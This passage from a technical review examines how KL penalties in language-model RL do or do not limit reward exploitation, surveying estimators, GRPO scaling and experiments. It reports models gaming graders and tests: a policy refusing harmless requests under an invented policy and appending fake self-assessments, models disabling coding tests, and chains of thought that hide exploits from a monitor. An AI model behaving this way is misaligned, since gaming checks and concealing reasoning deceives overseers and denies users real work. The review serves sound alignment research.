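where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with equal rewards still keep their initial odds, as under the intended KL, but the protection for rare exploits disappears. Suppose an exploit starts at one in a million, no other response earns any reward, and β is 0.1. Under the intended KL, the exploit reaches about 2% at the optimum. Under the forward KL it reaches 90%, and it would approach 90% from any smaller starting probability too, provided that training samples it.

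The two k3 rows in the table add up to the correct values (for example, 0.19 + 0.50 = 0.69). In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note that putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss recovers the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy.

### Long responses

Liu and colleagues treat a whole response as one choice, but training code usually applies the loss to each token separately. Tang and Munos show that this per-token loss gives at best part of the gradient, even with k2, because it leaves out each token's effect on the tokens that follow.

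Suppose a token that begins an exploit leads to 200 more tokens with an average log ratio of 0.05, which add 10 nats to the response's log ratio. A penalty in the reward can count those 10 nats against the first token, but a token-by-token loss counts only that token's own log ratio.

Applying the loss to the whole response avoids this problem but makes k3 even less stable, because r is then a ratio of whole-response probabilities. If a response's log ratio is −20, r is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 instead of k3 for this reason.

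### How much the choice matters in practice

Tang and Munos found little difference between putting k3 in the loss and using a correct gradient when the policy stayed close to its starting point. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001, both methods reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which meant starting much further from the reference. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while putting k3 in the loss reduced it little. Gradients that accounted for later tokens worked better still.

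Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on 7,300 mathematics problems, with β set to a high 0.5. These are their average scores on mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 16.0% | 19.0% |
| No penalty | 31.3% | 41.4% |
| k1 in loss | 30.9% | 41.8% |
| k2 in loss | 24.0% | 29.6% |
| k3 in loss | 24.1% | 31.4% |

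As the theory predicts, k1 in the loss performed about the same as no penalty. Someone who used it could easily conclude that KL penalties do nothing. k2 kept the policy closer to its starting point than k3 did, but both greatly reduced how much the models learned.

Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3, placing each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, sampling five responses per problem from the current policy, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at three of the four β values for Llama and at some for Qwen.

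The other two versions trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than k3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, Qwen's average relative gain was 6% on two mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, where the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the incorrect k3 than with the correct k2. The two studies use different values of β and assign the penalty to tokens differently. Even at the same β, the versions of the penalty differ in strength. Both studies show that the implementation can change the outcome, but neither shows that a correct gradient always gives a more accurate model.

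### When the samples come from an older policy

So far we have assumed that the samples come from the current policy. But when developers use one batch for several updates, the later updates learn from samples of a slightly older policy. GRPO corrects for this in the reward term by weighting each token by w, the same ratio of current to sampling probability that clipping limits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's KL term lacks this weight, and they correct it by replacing k3 with w · k3.

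If the token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 is sampled from a policy that still gave it 0.2, it appears too rarely in the samples, and k3 averages 0.075 instead of 0.105. Weighting that token by 0.4/0.2 = 2 and all other tokens by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 brings the average back to 0.105.

The weight also corrects the gradient if the code differentiates through it. Changing the policy changes which tokens it samples, and k3 alone in the loss leaves out this effect. The weight adds it back, which helps even on the first update, when every weight equals 1.

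*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a later DeepSeek model, adopts this correction. It reports that plain k3 gives very large, noisy updates when a sampled token is much less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, as in the −199 entry above, and that these updates can make training unstable.

The correction is still incomplete for long responses. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that an unbiased correction would multiply the weights of all tokens up to the current one. These products can become extreme. For example, if each of 1,000 tokens has a weight of 1.01, their product is about 21,000. Developers usually accept some bias to avoid the noise that such products would add.

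Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that the best version of their full method reached 52% on AIME 2025 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 41% for GRPO. However, they also changed the clipping, the selection of problems and the reward for long responses, so the gain can't be credited to the missing weight. They also measured KL from a copy of the policy that they updated periodically, so the result is weak evidence about a penalty toward the initial policy.

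Shah and colleagues tested older samples more directly by training a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Sampling and updating ran in parallel, so the samples lagged behind the policy. With β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable, while training without a penalty was unstable. None of the versions has an exactly correct gradient in this setting, so a penalty can help stabilize training even when its gradient is not exactly correct.

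### Setting β

The simplest approach is to fix β at a small value. The alternative is to choose a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust β. Lambert gives the rule that Ziegler and colleagues used:

- error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2
- new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 20, the error is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 updates. Lambert says runs with different random seeds end up at about the same KL divergence, which makes them easier to compare. He also says that developers who keep the penalty have since moved back to a small fixed β.

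A large enough reward can outweigh a fixed β, whereas a controller keeps raising β until the policy returns to the target distance. Even then, as Kwa and colleagues warned, the policy can exploit the reward while staying within that distance. If the code measures KL with k3 and the estimate is too low, the controller lets the policy drift further than the developer intended.

### Why the same β can mean different things

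GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation applies to the rewards but not to the KL term. This has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and multiplying β by the standard deviation. For pass/fail rewards, a group of 16 responses and a stated β of 0.04, the effective values are:

| Accepted responses | Standard deviation | Effective β |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 4 of 16 | 0.43 | 0.017 |
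| 1 of 16 | 0.24 | 0.010 |

The effective β is never more than half the stated value. It is lowest on problems where the checker accepts almost all or almost none of the responses, so the penalty on hard problems is weaker than the stated value suggests. But if all 16 responses earn the same score, only the penalty affects the update.

Learned rewards can produce a much larger distortion. Liu and colleagues give the example of four responses whose scores alternate between 0.99999 and 1.00001. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −0.87 and +0.87, so a negligible difference in score produces a full-sized update. A stated β of 0.04 then acts like one of about 0.0000005. If the difference comes from an error in the reward model, the division strengthens the incentive to exploit that error and nearly eliminates the penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for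 the standard deviation.

Other algorithms avoid this mismatch by subtracting the penalty from the reward before dividing by the standard deviation. The division then scales both by the same factor, so β still sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* avoids the mismatch by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Which penalty did an experiment test?

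When a policy exploits its reward despite a KL penalty, the code may not have computed the penalty described in the theory. If k1 was in the loss, the run effectively had no penalty. Standard GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which pushes back only weakly as a rare exploit becomes common. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards may have weakened the penalty further. Interpreting such a result requires knowing β, which KL estimator was used, whether it was in the reward or the loss, how old the samples were and how the rewards were processed. The measured KL divergence is also useful, preferably from k1 averaged over many fresh samples.

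The penalty can fail even when the code computes it correctly. An exact penalty still preserves the share of accepted answers that are exploits. It can also be weak relative to the reward. At a β of 0.001, it pushes back on a token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.9 with a strength of only 0.007, while the advantage of a rewarded response is often around 1.

No published study appears to have tested whether a corrected estimate reduces reward exploitation. Shah and colleagues assumed that their checker was always right, and Liu and colleagues, Tang and Munos, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured rewards, accuracy or KL divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies exploitation, but it compares a KL penalty with gradient regularisation. A direct test would train policies on a reward with known errors, using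 either plain k3 or a corrected version. It would have to match the runs by measured KL divergence, because at the same β the corrected version might reduce exploitation just by being stronger.

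## Experiments in which a second grader measures the true reward

Theory and training code don't establish how much the penalty helps in actual training runs. To measure this, researchers need to know the true reward throughout training, but paying people to grade every checkpoint would be slow and expensive, so they use two graders. The policy trains on a proxy reward from a weak grader, such as a small reward model, while the researchers also score its responses with a stronger grader or an exact check of the answer. This second score, often called the gold score, is not used in training. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the weak grader. Repeating the run at several values of β shows whether the penalty helps.

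### The gold score at a given distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for these studies. Its gold grader was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict those choices. They then used PPO to train GPT-3 policies against the proxies, with no KL penalty in most runs.

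As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score roughly follows the curve

gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants for a given proxy and the score starts at 0. Larger proxies have a smaller b, so their gold scores peak later and higher. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the score is back to 0 at d = exp(a/b). The second value of d is e times the first, so the KL divergence there is e², or about 7.4, times as large. If the gold score peaks at 10 nats, the curve puts the policy back where it started at 74 nats, and below that level from then on.

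One riddle from the paper, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the decline under best-of-N selection with a small proxy. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on single questions are noisy, though, and the best of 30,000 was a passable answer about potholes.

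Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one, but their gold scores were no higher. The penalty's only effect on the gold score was to make it level off earlier, which the researchers compare to stopping the run early.

Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiment had left open whether the KL penalty does anything that early stopping doesn't, and in this setting it did not. The penalty could still be useful, because a strong enough one makes the policy settle at some distance from the initial policy. If that distance is near the peak gold score, the final gold score is much better than that of a run that continues past the peak. But choosing the right β requires knowing where the peak is, and a developer who knows that could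 stop training there instead.

A larger proxy, or one trained on more comparisons, did raise the gold score. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. They add that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. PPO reached a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N selection for the same improvement, since a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same rise-and-fall curve to methods other than PPO, such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences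 as the gold score.

### A range of penalties against a trained judge

Gao and colleagues used ordinary reward models as proxies. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to LLM judges, using general instructions whose answers no program can check. Their gold grader was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges on about 164,000 of these scores, then used GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

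The first judges gave scores without reasoning. Most policies trained against them eventually earned the judge's maximum score of 9, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest did not prevent it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the KL penalty in the most favourable of these cases, with the 14-billion-parameter judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with the penalty coefficient β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy exploited the judge in much the same way at every value, and they conclude that this agrees with the result from Gao and colleagues.

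They write that the policies earned high rewards from the training judge when β was larger than 0.01. "Larger" may be a slip, since a weaker penalty leaves the policy freer to raise its reward and one would expect high rewards at the smaller values. The wording doesn't affect their conclusion about the gold score, but it does affect how to read the runs at 0.05 and 0.1. If those policies never reached high training rewards, the penalty was holding back learning without preventing the exploitation.

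The experiment also compares values of β rather than measured KL divergences, so it does not show how far each policy had moved from the initial policy when its gold score began to fall. None of the tested values stopped the exploitation. A β above 0.1 might have, perhaps by stopping most of the learning too.

### Judges that reason, and policies that deceive them

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained judges that reason before giving a score. They first taught the judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then used RL to reward them for matching its scores. Policies trained against these judges improved slowly on gpt-oss-120b's scores for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly reached a very high level. By the usual test of the two-grader design, these policies were not exploiting their judges.

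When the researchers read the responses, they found that the Llama model had stopped doing what users asked. Given a harmless request, such as a short essay on good habits, it refused and cited a made-up platform policy that banned exactly that request. It then inserted text that appeared to mark the end of its response and added an assessment praising the refusal as correct. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them used this strategy.

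The judges' instructions already required a very low score for any response written to manipulate the grader. Even after the researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this pattern, it gave the responses high scores. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the experiment and is used by the Arena-Hard benchmark to compare responses with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing portion, slightly above DeepSeek-R1. It scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts, but a policy trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses reached 86.2% on them using similar tricks.

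Gao and colleagues cautioned that their curves might not hold for policies that could manipulate a grader deliberately, which they thought their own policies were too weak to do. In this experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy found a strategy that exploited a grader many times its size, so the gold score stopped measuring the true reward.

The judges' accuracy on ordinary responses would not have predicted any of this. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

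| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a marking guide for each prompt | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation, then RL | 85.9 | Rises, through deceptive responses |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation, then RL | 89.3 | Rises, through deceptive responses |

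The policy trained against the judge with the highest agreement exploited that judge, and gpt-oss-120b did not rate the policy highly. gpt-oss-120b did give high ratings to the policies trained against the two judges that imitated its reasoning, but probably because those judges had inherited its weaknesses. A second grader can reveal exploitation only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. That is hard to guarantee when one grader learned from the other, and the researchers had to read the responses to discover the exploitation.

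The runs with reasoning judges had no KL penalty, so nobody knows whether one would have prevented the deception. An instruction-tuned Llama model rarely refuses harmless requests, so the penalty would be large for the first few words of the strategy. The rest might add little to the penalty, because a language model may be fairly likely to describe the policy once a response has begun to refuse on policy grounds. Similarly, Mixtral came to predict more silence from a teacher who had already fallen silent.

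### A judge that has the right answer

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, which avoids the problem of a gold grader that can be fooled. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues used this kind of check to test a reference-based reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The judge was the 1.5-billion-parameter model before training, so in half of the runs the policy and the judge started as the same model.

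The judge's prompt contained the problem, the correct answer, and the policy's reasoning and answer. It asked for a one-sentence assessment and a correctness score from 1 to 5, which the training code rescaled to between 0 and 2. The code also added points for following the required format. In a parallel set of runs, an exact check of the answer replaced the judge's score. The researchers measured accuracy on test problems with an exact check in both cases:

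| Training | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The judge was unreliable even with the correct answer in its prompt. Without regularisation, the small policy's score from the judge rose sharply, while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Its responses filled with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give high scores. The larger policy's accuracy ended at 1.9%, far below where it had started.

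The KL penalty prevented that collapse. The larger policy finished at 55.5% accuracy, 18 points above where it started, which is the clearest case in these experiments of a penalty limiting the exploitation of a reasoning reward. The evidence for the smaller policy is much weaker. The penalty raised its accuracy by 3.5 points, but the three unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers give no standard deviation for the larger policy.

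Even where the penalty worked, it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With the same β, the larger policy reached 72.4% when an exact check supplied the reward, 17 points more than with the judge. The gap for the smaller policy was 20 points. Replacing the judge with an exact check raised accuracy more than adding a penalty did. A stronger judge also helped. Ackermann and colleagues tried judges with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and found that a policy trained with gradient regularisation and the weakest judge did about as well as an unregularised policy trained with a stronger one.

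Gradient regularisation, which penalises large training gradients to steer the policy toward flat optima, did best in every column. But the comparison with the KL penalty isn't entirely even. The researchers took both β and the strength of gradient regularisation from earlier experiments on human preferences without tuning them, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and used the better one.

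### Why the penalty helped with one judge and not another

Part of the apparent disagreement between the GSM8K result and the other two comes from what each study compared. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence, while Ackermann and colleagues compared them at the end of training, when the unregularised policy was well past its best performance. If the penalty only slows the policy's movement away from the initial policy, or stops it sooner, it will look useless in the first comparison and very effective in the second. The 1.5B result would contradict Gao and colleagues' result only if the penalised policy beat the best checkpoint of the unpenalised run, or beat the unpenalised policy at the same divergence.

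This doesn't explain why Liu, Yu and colleagues found no benefit, since they followed the gold score throughout training. Their penalties may have been weaker than they appear from β alone, because GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation within a group but doesn't rescale the KL penalty. Suppose an exploit raises the judge's score from 6 to 9, and the standard deviation is 1. The extra 3 points would outweigh up to 30 nats of KL divergence with β = 0.1, the strongest penalty they tried, and up to 3,000 nats with β = 0.001. As the policy approaches the maximum score, its responses earn more similar scores. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the extra 3 points would outweigh up to 150 nats even with β = 0.1.

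Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without this division. The judge's score could add at most 2 points to the reward. If an exploit earned 0.8 more than honest answers, a β of 0.05 would allow only 16 nats of KL divergence. By this estimate, their 0.05 was a stricter penalty than the other study's 0.1. The calculation is illustrative and assumes an exact KL penalty, whereas they put k3 in the loss. k3 penalizes abandoning common tokens more strongly, which may have helped keep their policies writing ordinary solutions.

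Whether a KL penalty prevents an exploit also depends on how far the exploit is from the initial policy. The initial policy would hardly ever write a solution full of stray brackets and made-up tags, so a penalty can outweigh the reward for that exploit while still allowing ordinary solutions. A judge that scores essays and advice may overrate confident phrasing or extra detail, which are much closer to what the initial policy already writes. Exploiting those errors may take no more KL divergence than a real improvement, in which case no value of β can discourage the exploit without also discouraging the improvement.

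This might explain why the penalty did more against the weaker judge. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters and no special training makes crude mistakes, which a policy can exploit only with strange text. The 14-billion-parameter judge was trained on 164,000 scores, and text that exploited its remaining mistakes may have looked more like good writing. This is a conjecture, because neither study measured how likely its exploits were under the initial policy. Computing the log ratios of exploiting responses would be an easy way to check it.

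The length of training probably matters as well. If a penalty only delays exploitation, a short run can end before the exploitation starts. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, and those trained with reasoning judges reached their most effective strategy only after about 700. The GSM8K experiments were much smaller, and one run with the 0.5-billion-parameter model took 84 minutes on eight processors.

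### What the penalty costs when the check is exact

On GSM8K, an exact check supplied the reward, so the policy had little to exploit. The penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The standard deviations were 0.3 and 1.2 points, so this loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger model, which started at 37.5%, lost only half a point. The smaller one started at 3.0% and needed to change much more.

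The smaller model's loss probably comes from accompanying changes in wording, format and length, which are also penalised. The penalised objective itself does not explain the loss. Raising accuracy from 3% to 52% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.1 nats. With β = 0.05, that divergence lowers the reward by 0.06, while the gain in correctness adds almost 1 point.

The reward in these runs was not wholly exact because it included points for format. A correct answer earned 2 points and perfect formatting up to 3, so a wrong answer in the right format could earn more than a correct one in the wrong format. Without regularisation, the smaller policy scored higher on format but solved fewer problems than it did with gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues call this a kind of reward exploitation. It is mild, since the designers wanted the format but gave it too much weight, and the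 obvious remedy would be to change the weights.

They make a similar claim about MATH. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward of up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point for signs of step-by-step reasoning, such as numbered lists or the words "First" and "Finally". To see which problems improved, they sorted the test questions into groups by how well the initial policy did on each subject and difficulty level:

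| Initial accuracy of the group | Before RL | No regularisation, step 250 | No regularisation, step 1,000 | Gradient regularisation, step 250 | Gradient regularisation, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 39.8% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
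| Over 80% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

After step 250, the unregularised policy improved only on the easiest group of questions and got worse on the other four. The researchers conclude that it had learned to concentrate on easy questions, which they regard as exploiting the reward even though it is rule-based.

The numbers fit that reading only loosely. The largest decline, 2.3 points, was in the second-easiest group, and the smallest, 0.9 points, was in the hardest. A policy that had started to memorise its training problems might show a similar pattern, and so might one that was learning to use numbered lists to earn points. When an exact check marks answers correctly, a policy gains nothing by neglecting hard problems unless improving on easy ones interferes with solving hard ones. None of the MATH runs used a KL penalty, so they don't test whether one would have helped.

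### Rewarding the probability of a stored answer

Some newer methods use a stored answer without a judge or an exact check. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) presents VeriFree, whose reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the stored answer after its reasoning. On average, this reward equals the one the policy would get if it wrote an answer and received 1 for an exact match, but it is less noisy.

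The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unlikely token can make it very small. *RLPR* (2025) reports that this makes the reward noisy and too sensitive to small variations such as synonyms, and uses the average of the token probabilities instead. For example, if nine tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and the tenth has 0.01, the product is 0.004 while the average is 0.81. Averaging keeps a synonym from lowering the reward much, but the reward also stays high when the unlikely token is the one that makes the answer correct. A policy could therefore earn most of the reward by making the predictable parts of an answer more predictable.

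In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards with several that use logarithms, including the log-probability of the stored answer and JEPO, which takes the log of the average probability over a group of reasoning attempts. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers, where exact matching could serve as the second grader. They also trained the models on long proofs and general instructions, for which exact matching was not a usable grader.

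These are the results for Llama:

| Reward | MATH, most likely answer | MATH, sampled answer | Length of reasoning on proofs (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.1% | 10.8% | 474 |
| Exact match | 42.7% | 41.4% | – |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2% | 41.4% | 470 |
| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0% | 38.4% | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 9 |

On MATH, the second grader's scores showed no sign of serious exploitation. When models gave their most likely answer, those trained on probability-based rewards did at least as well as those trained on exact matching. Models trained on log-probability did worse when their answers were sampled. That reward heavily penalizes assigning almost no probability to a correct answer, so the model learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers.

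These runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but it probably doesn't explain the good results. A probability can rise by at most 1, and at that β, a gain of 1 would offset the penalty for 1,000 nats of divergence.

On proofs, by contrast, the log-probability reward shrank Llama's reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, including the tokens that mark where the reasoning begins and ends, so the model had in effect stopped reasoning. Its reward still rose, to almost the same level as that of a model trained by ordinary imitation to write the proof directly. Qwen's reasoning shrank in the same way, and so did both models' reasoning on general instructions. VeriFree's reward avoided the collapse on proofs only because the models learned nothing from it there. The probability of reproducing a long proof word for word is practically zero, whatever the reasoning.

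The mathematics of the reward suggests how it can rise without any reasoning. Write z for the reasoning and a* for the stored answer. For each sampled z, the log-probability reward has the gradient

log π(a*|z) · ∇ log π(z) + ∇ log π(a*|z)

The first term is ordinary RL, which makes a line of reasoning more likely if it led to a high reward. The second is ordinary imitation, which makes the stored answer more likely after whatever reasoning the policy wrote. Because the policy supplies its own reward, it can raise the reward through the second term just by learning what the stored proofs look like. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the stored answer, so the first term favoured shorter reasoning from the start.

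The main runs on proofs and general instructions had no KL penalty. Adding a stronger KL penalty to stop the reasoning from shrinking kept it long, but the policy scored worse. An explicit penalty on short reasoning had the same effects. In another attempt, the model first practised writing proofs after a piece of reasoning, which kept the length stable but did no better than imitation.

The KL penalty preserved a visible chain of thought, which someone might value for its own sake, but the policy's predictions of the stored proofs got worse. Whether the penalty helped therefore depends on what the designers wanted. The performance measure was also essentially the reward itself, since no second grader checked whether the models could write a valid proof. The collapse may not be permanent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that JEPO's developers trained for about ten times as long, and that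 their models eventually did better than imitation on long answers.

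## Experiments in coding environments with loopholes

To measure exploitation in coding tasks, researchers leave a loophole in the tests that supply the reward, then count the responses that pass those tests but fail a separate check that the policy can't influence. This avoids relying on a stronger grader, which may share the weaker grader's mistakes. Few of these experiments vary the KL penalty. The results of those few suggest that the penalty slows exploitation at best, and that it can make exploitation harder to notice in the chain of thought.

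### Counting exploits

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small version of this design. The model must combine a few numbers, using each once, to reach a target. It returns two files, one with the problem and its solution and the other with the test. The proxy reward depends mainly on whether the test passes, but the model can edit both files, so it can weaken the test or make the problem easier. The true reward, which is never used in training, checks the answer against the original problem.

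Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO. Two learned to exploit the test, while the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then added a stage before RL in which models imitated about 15,600 responses from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. All the responses had passed the test, but about 1.2% had passed by cheating. The models still cheated very rarely after imitation. By the end of RL, however, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was exploiting the test in 96% of its responses. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before imitation, the model's exploitation rate was near zero after the same RL.

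The imitation stage also affected which exploit the model learned. The Qwen model almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini had done. A smaller model that learned to exploit through RL alone changed the target number instead.

Khalifa and colleagues don't list a KL weight among their training settings, so the study can't show what a penalty would have done. It does show why the initial policy matters, because a penalty would normally measure distance from the model after imitation, which has already learned to cheat a little. When the model can't solve a problem and the reward is pass/fail, an exploit that starts at 1% of responses stays below half at the penalised optimum only if the KL weight β is above about 0.22. For an exploit that starts at one in a million, the threshold is about 0.07.

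A policy can also exploit a checker that it can't edit. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. The model sees which trains go east and what their cars look like, and has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak checker tests only whether the answer labels those trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes. A stricter checker renames the trains and cars first, so that a real rule still works but a list of names fails.

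Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for about 500 steps each. One copy got its reward from the weak checker and the other from the strict one. For the copy trained with the weak checker, both checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. The weak checker's score then kept rising while the strict checker's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

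Both runs used Olmo 3's default settings, and Helff and colleagues neither varied the KL penalty nor reported its weight. Their experiment shows that a weak checker can cause exploitation, but not whether a penalty would have reduced it. They also tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles. Olmo-3-32B gave no answers that passed only the weak checker, while Olmo-3.1-32B, which had more RL of the same kind, gave 13. The number is small, but it fits the earlier evidence that exploitation can appear only after longer training.

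### The same loopholes at several penalty strengths

Golechha, Black and Bloom did vary the KL penalty in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, and wanted to reproduce a study by the AI company Anthropic using open models. In that study, models that learned to exploit coding tests also began to misbehave in unrelated situations.

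The experiments used programming contest problems, with the easy ones removed and three loopholes left in the test setup. Each loophole let a program pass the tests even if its answers were wrong. In the main comparison, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for following the required format.

Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, using KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to exploit the tests at most of these settings. In further runs with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, they also tried β = 0.1 and different descriptions of the loopholes. This model learned to exploit the tests faster and more consistently when β was lower.

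The penalty held exploitation back somewhat. But a KL penalty can slow any kind of learning, and these models could solve very few of the problems without exploiting loopholes. The experiment therefore can't show whether the penalty slowed exploitation more than it would have slowed honest improvement, which a developer who wants honest improvement without exploitation needs to know.

The size of the reward helps explain why the penalty didn't prevent exploitation. At β = 0.02, a gain of 4 points offsets the penalty on 200 nats of KL divergence. If the code divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, the gain still offsets the penalty on at least 100 nats. Raising an exploit's frequency from one in 1,000 responses to all of them takes only about 7 nats, although other changes in the text would add to that.

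### Exploits that the chain of thought leaves out

In the runs with a penalty, Golechha and colleagues unexpectedly found that the models often reasoned as if they were trying to solve the problem, then submitted code that exploited the tests. The models did this even though the system prompt had told them that their reasoning must match their output.

The same researchers examined this in June 2026 in *Preliminary investigation*, a UK AISI post on KL penalties and the chain of thought. They chose problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time before training. They call a chain of thought unfaithful if it doesn't match the output that follows, for example when the model exploits the tests without first mentioning it. A language model monitor labelled the responses.

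Olmo-3-32B, trained with three random seeds, and Qwen-2.5-32B, trained with one, learned to exploit the tests both without a KL penalty and with one (β = 0.02). All other settings were the same. The chain of thought was less faithful with the penalty for all three Olmo seeds. For Qwen, about 70% of the chains of thought were unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

The Qwen figures come from one pair of runs, so they could partly reflect chance. The Olmo result is firmer, and an earlier pair of runs with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave a similar result. Both of those runs had similar exploitation rates, but the one with the penalty had much more unfaithful reasoning. The GPT-OSS models are harder to interpret because UK AISI found that they had learned to write two consecutive pieces of reasoning, only one of which described the exploit.

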